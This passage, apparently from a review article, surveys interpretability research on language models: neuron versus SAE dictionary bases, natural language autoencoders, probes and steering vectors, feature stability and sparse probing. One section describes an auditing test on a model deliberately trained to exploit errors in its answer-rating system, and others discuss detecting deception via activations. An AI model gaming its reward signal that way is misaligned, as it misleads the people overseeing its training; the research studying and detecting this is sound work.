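|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
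| Man bites dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The model can check whether the man is the victim by taking the dot product with B·man, which is (0, 0, 0, 1). The result is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. In a real network, the two roles need not occupy separate positions. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, the vectors for different roles will be nearly orthogonal anyway. But there will be more interference, because twice as many features share the space.

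The attention heads in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could do this. They copy information from one token to another and multiply it by a matrix on the way. But each head's matrix covers only a small part of the space, and different heads are not guaranteed to write in nearly orthogonal directions.

Two roles aren't enough for longer sentences. "A dog bites a man and a cat bites a child" has the same biters and the same victims as "A dog bites a child and a cat bites a man", so the sums are again identical. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a tree that would solve this. The vector for each branching point is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors for its two branches. Applying this first to each bite and then to the sentence gives

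M₁M₁·dog + M₁M₂·man + M₂M₁·cat + M₂M₂·child

The order of multiplication matters for most matrices, so each of the four animals and people has a different product in front of it. Swapping the man and the child therefore changes the sum.

A model could also spread the relation over several tokens. For example, it could add a vector p to the activations for "dog" and "man", and a vector q to those for "cat" and "child", to mark which tokens belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas call such labels ID vectors and cite earlier work that proposed them. On its own, p has no meaning, since it might label a dog in one text and a bank loan in the next, so anyone trying to name its feature would probably give up. Other relations might be visible only by comparing two tokens, such as when one activation is roughly a fixed matrix times the other plus a fixed vector. An SAE could miss these relations because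 it reconstructs one activation at a time.

Binding would also give dictionaries a new kind of duplicate feature. An SAE trained on sums of the form Ax + By would probably learn one feature for a dog as biter and another for a dog as victim. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. They differ from split features, which represent narrower concepts than "dog", and from features that tile a curve.

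Echoes could mislead people who want to steer a model. A layer might add to each token's activation a copy of information about the previous token, transformed by a matrix A. If v is the direction for toxic content, a probe trained on words that follow toxic ones will find Av. But v, which represents the current word's own toxicity, may have more influence on what the model writes next, in which case subtracting Av would do little. The best steering vector might be a mixture of v and Av that researchers could find only by experiment.

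Wattenberg and Viégas consider it an open question whether real networks behave like this. Settling it would require finding the matrices in a trained model. A single matrix should turn "dog as biter" into "dog as victim" and do the same for hundreds of other nouns, and swapping the roles in the activation should change the model's answer about who bit whom. This would supplement dictionaries more than replace them, because the entries would still be directions and the matrices would show which entries are related.

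### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire and, with Olah, found one of the standard examples of these neurons in 2019.

That example came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The two researchers interpreted this as superposition, believing that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media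 Monitor* (2026).

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to the network's architecture. A version with the same size and training data, but with changes that other researchers had made to help deep layers learn, had 99 to 100 per cent easily interpretable neurons in that layer. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts to save room. Instead, they had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for kinds of car, which looks like feature splitting in the network itself.

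The essay's preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

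The new figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron detected the letters "iy" at the start of training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining neurons that look polysemantic. However, people can find a link between almost any two things after the fact, so the best evidence for such a chain comes from observing each step during training. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings.

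### Goodfire's tests of sparsity and description

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

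They also traced which earlier parts of the network make each neuron fire and which later parts use its output, then grouped firings with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some remained polysemantic by this standard.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

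- A language model used them to distinguish texts on which a neuron fires from random texts, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- It used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.
- It used them to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

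The test against random text is the easiest to pass. For example, the description "ships" would pass even if the neuron fires only on the Titanic. The simulation test is harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

The result on sparsity looks weaker in a larger comparison. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original test also left out an expert that is always active. With it included, Goodfire's model needed about 12 per cent of its active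 neurons.

A person can't read 286,000 neurons for each token, but most tasks don't require it. When researchers trace the circuit behind one behaviour, they need only the neurons that affect it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features for this purpose.

Another objection is that results about neurons depend on the texts that researchers examine. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that people want interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on familiar text may fail where it is most needed. The post proposes testing neurons on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's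 safeguards. The objection also applies to SAE features, but Goodfire presents neurons as a way to study a model on its own terms, and a neuron whose apparent function changed with the dataset would weaken that case.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most descriptions of a neuron concern the inputs that make it fire. One can also ask what the neuron does to the model's activation when it fires. Each neuron has a fixed output vector w. If its strength on a token is a, it adds a·w to the activation, so the combined output of a layer of neurons is

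Σ aᵢwᵢ

This sum has the same form as the SAE's, but it is exact and uses the model's own vectors. The strengths can also be negative, in which case a neuron pushes in the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on, and also try using neurons as detectors.

Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely on two prompts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the inputs it fires on, the neuron looks polysemantic, because the two prompts have little to do with each other. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

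Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They read the output vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages such tables over many tokens. Anthropic noted in October 2026 that some tokens are noisy enough to corrupt the average, so the 1 per cent figure depends partly on how well the lens works.

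Even if every neuron had one clear output, a concept could still need many neurons. For example, "John" is only part of the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. A concept that needs many neurons would still be a sum, but of neurons instead of learned features.

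Neurons also produce only part of an activation, since attention heads add to it too. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that models use superposition in the activations that pass between layers but not in the neurons. The activations must hold far more information than they have dimensions, but superposition in every part of the network would create too much interference. If so, neurons could be readable, but reading a whole activation would still require a dictionary.

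For neurons to replace dictionaries, their descriptions would have to remain accurate on unfamiliar text. Researchers would also have to show that a fairly small, stable set of neurons covers a broad concept such as deception, including examples they did not use to choose the set.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the dictionary with written text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an NLA built from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone.

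Training reduces the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions. It has no correct descriptions to learn from because no one knows what they would be.

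The two models could develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both on summaries written by another model, which they ask to imagine the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next token. At that stage, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so the descriptions seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning.

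Sentences have an advantage over lists of features because they can express relations. The features "dog", "man" and "bites" don't specify who bites whom without some form of binding. A verbalizer may also be able to decode information that a model stores non-linearly.

In one test, AI agents tried to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that rated its answers. SAE features revealed particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its weights contained information about the motive, and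 it may not have taken all of its answer from the activation.

Interventions give better evidence that the descriptions concern something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed one couplet with "rabbit", and at the end of the previous line, the NLA described a plan to use that rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description. They then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The steering succeeded about half the time, and the model then usually ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

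### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

NLAs often make false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They had expected this difference to reduce false claims during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, even though the descriptions also became more useful for making predictions.

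Both can happen because the training score rewards a description for leading the reconstructor close to the right activation, whether or not each claim is true. If the activations for different Korean kings lie close together, naming the wrong king still brings the reconstruction close to the target. Reconstruction therefore tests what *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls sufficiency (the description contains enough to rebuild the activation) but not faithfulness (what the description says about the activation's role is true).

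*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the correct description of an activation scored better than a description of some other activation in all 320 comparisons. When matching a description with one of 40 activations, the method succeeded 95 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. But changing one token of a description moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, and the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation, so the change can only bring the error to somewhere between 20.4 and 23.6 degrees. If the edit makes a true claim false but moves the reconstruction closer to the true activation, the false version gets the better score.

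This is especially a problem for a concept such as deception, where "the model believes the answer is correct" and "the model believes the answer is incorrect" differ by very little text. To replace a dictionary, an NLA would need a score that reliably falls when a single claim is false, or interventions that test each claim separately. It would also have to use less compute, since writing hundreds of tokens for every activation is impractical over long texts.

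Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to write examples instead of descriptions, which avoids the problem of unverifiable claims. Given a direction, the trained model writes a text that should activate it strongly, and researchers can check this by running the text through the original model. The examples activated 89 per cent of the SAE features that Feng held out of training. People still have to work out what about a text activates the direction, which is the same difficulty they face when naming features in a dictionary.

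## Where the accounts overlap and where their predictions differ

The same activations can fit several of the accounts at once. Suppose a model represents each day of the week with three numbers. The first two place the day on a circle, and the third is 1 for every day and 0 for all other words. Monday is then (1, 0, 1), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 1) and Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97, 1).

A supporter of the linear account could describe these activations with seven directions, one per day. A supporter of the hierarchical account could use a parent vector for "day", (0, 0, 1), and seven refinements at right angles to it, such as (0.62, 0.78, 0) for Tuesday. On the manifold account, the seven points are samples from one circle. All three descriptions reproduce every activation exactly.

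This overlap is general. As noted earlier, the linear account is the special case of the manifold account in which every manifold is a ray. In the other direction, k directions are enough for any manifold inside a k-dimensional subspace, because every point there is a weighted sum of k vectors that span it. (If the weights can't be negative, a circle around the origin takes three directions instead of two.)

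Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder would use such a set of k directions for the whole manifold if the dictionary contains one, the dictionary reconstructs the manifold well, and the cosine between any two of its directions is below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that bends through six dimensions. A dictionary full of related features is unlikely to stay below it.

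Ordinary features can also produce curves. Peng and colleagues show that correlated strengths are enough, even when the features' directions are unrelated. Suppose "morning", "afternoon" and "night" have directions at right angles, and each fades out as the next fades in. The activation moves from (1, 0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1) and back to the start, forming a closed loop from three features. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries, small sets of features reproduced the manifolds for dates and colours.

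The strictest versions of the accounts conflict. Park and colleagues' simplex would need six dimensions for seven sibling days, whereas the circle has two. But most of the dispute is about whether to treat "Tuesday", "day" or the whole circle as the unit. That depends on which of them researchers would find again in another dictionary, could alter with predictable effects on the model, and could understand without looking at the others.

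### Why good reconstruction doesn't settle it

Training a dictionary of each kind and comparing how well they rebuild the activations may not show which account is right, since a better score may only mean that the dictionary has more freedom. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained block-sparse featurizers on an image model and found that reconstruction improved whenever they added more blocks, let more blocks be active at once or gave each block more dimensions. They therefore compared the number of bits each description needs.

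A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, even when the linear account is true. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, so the linear account was true of these data by construction. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

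The same researchers trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When a few features had to detect a labelled concept, the baselines scored 0.69, against 0.72. One baseline was only partly random, because its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This allows a learned component of up to 0.6 times a direction's length.

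### Each type of autoencoder assumes a shape

The choice of dictionary also affects which account seems right. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each feature can be active only in a certain region of activation space, and that the shape of this region depends on the encoder.

With a ReLU encoder, a feature is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. With a TopK encoder, a feature is active when its strength is among the k largest. Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of strengths (ignoring offsets), so the regions where features are active are wedges that spread out from the origin. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, as if every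 concept had the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. In two dimensions, the best ReLU feature scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than about 0.5 for one that a line couldn't separate. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

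They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures an activation's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters, and its features covered the classes well in a small language model and an image model. But SpaDE is also built on an assumption, that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept into needlessly small pieces. Finding local tiles with SpaDE is therefore weak evidence that the network is organised in tiles, just as finding directions with a ReLU SAE is weak evidence for the linear account.

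Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, but Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that these plots can't show which SAE is better at extracting concepts. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that even if a dictionary has blocks of directions, training won't necessarily gather a concept into one block.

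### A probe is not a steering vector

Tests that read or change a concept avoid some of these problems, but their results are easy to combine wrongly. One can apply an invertible linear map A to a layer's activations and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that this affects steering vectors and probes differently. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe's weights w must give the same score as before, so they become (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

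Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1), and A doubles the first coordinate. The activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4) and the steering vector becomes (2, 1). The probe becomes (0.5, 1), so its score on the activation is still 7. The cosine between the steering vector and the probe falls from 1 to 0.8, although the network behaves exactly as it did before.

Researchers store a probe's weights and a steering vector as lists of numbers of the same length, so they often treat them as the same kind of direction. Comparing them by cosine similarity makes sense only if we have a reason to treat angles between activations as meaningful, and using a probe's weights as a steering vector also requires a fixed scale. Without such a reason, an accurate probe for deception would not show that adding its weights makes a model more deceptive, and an effective steering vector would not show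 that measuring activations along it detects deception.

Even a single vector can play two roles. In a well-known study of refusal, Andy Arditi and others added a vector to a model's activations, which has an effect that depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. They also separately removed the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. According to the group-action paper, neither result is enough to establish that conclusion.

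The paper accepts that the angles inside a trained network are facts about that network, since it has one particular set of weights, but argues that anyone who generalises from those angles should first show that they recur across training runs. The problem is worse in attention heads, which compare two sets of vectors called queries and keys. Stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor changes the angles among the keys but not the comparison, so those angles alone mean little. This change doesn't affect the activations passed between layers, which most SAE research studies.

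### What each account predicts

The table compares simple versions of the accounts. Some of its predictions for directions and hierarchies come from Peng and colleagues, and some for curved surfaces come from Bhalla and colleagues. The rest follow from the arguments in earlier sections.

| Observation | Directions | Hierarchy | Curved surfaces | Wrong units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features needed for one concept as the dictionary grows | A few, and the number settles | One, then several as the parent splits, then a parent again alongside its children | More and more, as the tiles get smaller | No settled number |
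| Features active together | Those whose concepts occur together in the data | A child and its parent, unless the child has absorbed it | Neighbours on the surface, but not distant points | Combinations that leave out how the parts are related |
| Different training runs | The same features return | Common parents and children return, but mixtures of them vary | Individual features vary, but the space they span returns | Features may return without being units the model uses |
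| Steering with one feature | Changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone | A parent promotes all its children, and a child only its own branch | Works over short distances, then pushes activations off the surface | Weak or partial effect |
| A detector on new cases | Keeps working | A parent's detector works on new children, but a child's fails on its siblings | Works near the training values and gets worse further away | Works only if the same habits or mechanisms are involved |

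Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. Two features may never be active together because they cover different parts of a curve, like Monday and Tuesday, or because one has absorbed the other, like "dog" and "animal". One could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the overlap between features falls steadily with distance along the supposed curve, or whether a broad feature has gaps at particular words.

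The evidence on growing dictionaries is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that their larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. When they grouped the same data into clusters instead, the clusters shrank as their number increased. They also found 114,762 parent–child pairs in one dictionary by looking at which features were active together. These results favour directions arranged in hierarchies, at least in embedding models. But Bhalla and colleagues found dilution for days, years and colours in Llama, as the manifold account predicts. The hierarchical and manifold accounts could each be right about different concepts.

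### Do the same features come back?

An SAE starts training with random weights set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary lists a network's real units, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

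Bhalla and colleagues' account of tiling suggests that the differences between runs have a pattern. To see whether they do, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They counted a feature as present in another run if its cosine similarity with some direction in that run was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent appeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8 per cent.

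The unstable features mostly responded to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. Switching them off harmed the model's predictions much less than switching off stable features, even though the researchers switched off four times as many because they were less common. Yet the unstable features of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another. An artificial example shows how this can happen. When 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but their features for the plane changed from run to run.

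This matches the manifold account's prediction only loosely. The subspace of unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, which is far too large for the surface of one concept, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way. Their control experiment, on a GPT-2 with random weights, is more decisive. Few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so recurrence across seeds is a better test of a feature than a plausible label.

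Some of the instability may come from the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the strengths in one step, and its mistakes influence which directions the dictionary learns. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with ConSDL, which searches for the best sparse sum separately for each input. It then corrects the chosen strengths, which the sparsity penalty makes too small, and discourages nearly identical directions from being active together.

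On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. This supports using agreement as a guide when the true features are unknown. But Choi and colleagues made these data by adding up directions, so the result assumes that the linear account is correct. If a concept is actually a curve, a method might split it into the same arbitrary pieces on every run.

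They then tested two image models and two small language models with three seeds each. Matched ConSDL directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. The difference was clearer in 12,288-entry dictionaries for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. About 9,000 ConSDL features were consistent across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a standard ReLU SAE.

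The extra features tend to be narrower. In a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 entries, one feature stood for golden retrievers. In the larger dictionary, six features had similar directions and responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries instead kept almost the same retriever feature at both sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98.

The retriever direction in the small dictionary is close to a sum of the six new ones in the larger dictionary. Each of the six has a cosine of 0.65 to 0.75 with the old direction and about 0.5 with each of the other five. If every pair among the six had a cosine of exactly 0.5, their average would have a cosine of 0.85 to 0.98 with the old direction. The six often respond to the same images, unlike features that have absorbed a parent or that cover separate parts of a curve. They could be genuine parts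 of the concept or overlapping pieces of a retriever manifold.

The example also shows that which method looks more stable can depend on how stability is measured. Peng and colleagues treat features that survive in larger dictionaries as evidence for atomic features. The ReLU retriever feature does better on that test, but ConSDL does better overall on agreement between seeds. Peng and colleagues would presumably expect a general retriever feature to return in a still larger ConSDL dictionary, but Choi and colleagues did not report testing this.

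ConSDL's features detected labelled concepts about as well as those of the best SAEs, so their greater consistency brought no clear advantage there. ConSDL also relies on the kind of stronger search that Bricken and colleagues avoided, so CLIP may not use the six retriever features separately. To find out, someone would have to change one of these features and see whether CLIP's response to a retriever changes as expected.

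## How many learned features a labelled concept needs

If a concept is a short sum of features, a detector that uses only a few features should work almost as well as one that uses the whole activation. Sparse probing tests this version of claim (c), which limits the number of terms. Researchers run labelled examples through the model and the SAE and record how strongly each feature is active. They keep the k features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then fit a linear classifier to those k strengths.

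Suppose the concept is "basketball player" and the examples are names of athletes. A feature for basketball teams averages 3.0 on basketball players and 0.2 on other athletes, a feature for height averages 1.0 and 0.4, and a feature for sport averages 4.0 on both. The differences are 2.8, 0.6 and 0, so the method picks the team feature first and the height feature second. The sport feature has the highest averages but can't separate the two groups.

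The method ranks features one at a time, so it may keep two that are nearly identical or drop one that helps only in combination with others. The smallest k that works is therefore an upper limit on the number of features the concept needs.

### 113 concepts in a language model

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran sparse probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to harder ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used the last token's activation in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. They limited each probe to k = 16 features so that a person could read through them, or k = 128 for better accuracy.

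The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the standard methods, which were an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation and four alternatives, including decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. If they had picked the winner on the test data, a large enough collection of SAE probes would have won some tasks by luck.

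| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Selected for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced data | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Mislabelled data | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped | No better than a linear probe |
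| Shifted data | Translated or altered test examples, on 8 tasks | Often worse than a linear probe |

In the last two conditions, validation data is a poor guide to test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with the linear probe. The SAE probe didn't help in these conditions either, although the researchers had expected features to help most when data were scarce or messy, because a probe restricted to meaningful units has fewer ways to fit noise. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, though they didn't repeat the test on shifted data.

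One apparent success for SAE probes came from a weak comparison. When they could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, they beat the standard methods on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. But the standard methods still used only the last token. When the researchers added a linear probe that could also use the whole text to the comparison, the figure dropped to 8.7 per cent.

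These results are better evidence about how useful the learned features are than about what concepts consist of. A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, so it would be hard to beat even if every concept were a short sum of features. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they consider it reasonable to pursue more ambitious SAEs, but say this is different from thinking the current ones are great.

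The way the score changes with k is more informative. If a concept consisted of four features, the score should climb until k reached four and then level off. On almost all the tasks, it kept rising as k went from 1 to 512. A few tasks had a sharp jump at some value of k, but most improved fairly smoothly. For some concepts, though, one feature is nearly enough. The table compares the best single feature, out of 128 candidates, with a linear probe on the whole activation:

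| Concept | AUROC, one feature | AUROC, whole activation | Automatic description of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | Rooms in a house |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations |
| Basketball player | 0.943 | 0.995 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Spam | 0.907 | 0.999 | Text messaging |
| Question about beliefs | 0.638 | 0.985 | Status or condition in technical or medical contexts |

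The feature for fake news seems to track conspiracy theories, and the one for spam seems to track text messages. These often accompany the concepts, but fake news doesn't always involve a conspiracy theory, and most text messages aren't spam.

### Does "politician" need eight features?

To find out why SAE probes did badly on shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks and kept the eight features with the largest differences for each. One language model described the features, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. The researchers then refitted the probes with fewer features, dropping the least relevant first. If irrelevant features had misled the original probes, the smaller probes should do better on shifted examples.

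Pruning from eight features to one raised the AUROC for two tasks, by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the researchers conclude that the concept requires all eight features. But they also write that the score "increases by 0.077 after pruning", which would support the opposite conclusion. Their appendix lists this task as the one where pruning fails, so the 0.077 is probably a decrease. The appendix plots the scores for one to eight features, but no table in the paper lists the values that would confirm this.

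Even a real drop of 0.077 would be weak evidence that the concept needs eight features, because the experiment didn't try more than eight and the score might have kept rising. The paper's tables show that this version of the concept is hard to read by any linear method. On unshifted examples, a linear probe on the whole activation scores only 0.750. On a different dataset, which covers the occupations of people in Wikidata, the same kind of probe identifies politicians with a score of 0.981. The number of features that "politician" needs may therefore depend on which politicians are in the dataset.

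Removing irrelevant features recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on shifted data. A bigger problem was that the relevant features were too narrow. The main "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A feature for laboratory equipment, ranked last of the eight, did slightly better on the French sentences, at 0.65.

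### Matching features to labelled images

Studies of image models often start with one feature per concept. *SPARC* (2025), for example, fits a classifier to the single best feature for each of 432 labels in Open Images, a large collection of photographs. The classifiers' scores can be used to rank dictionaries, but they don't show how much a second feature would help.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared single features with small sets of features, using two image collections labelled by people. CUB contains photographs of birds with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

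The score for each match is F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). The precision P is the share of the detector's positive images that have the label, and the recall R is the share of labelled images that it finds. Suppose ten images are labelled as showing birds with striped breasts. Feature A is active on six of them and on no other image, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. Feature B is active on the remaining four and on one image of a plain bird, so its F1 is 0.53. A detector that fires when either feature is active finds all ten labelled images and one image without the label, so its F1 is 0.95.

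Their method builds such sets by adapting matching pursuit to yes-or-no labels. After each choice, it sets aside the images on which the chosen feature is active and looks for the feature that best matches the remaining labelled images. It stops when the F1 no longer improves or the set reaches a maximum size, usually three. Precision matters most in choosing a feature, because later features can add images that were missed but can't remove false positives.

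Sets of up to three features beat single features for all four types of SAE, on both collections. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute in one SAE, half of the attributes used five or fewer and very few used more than ten.

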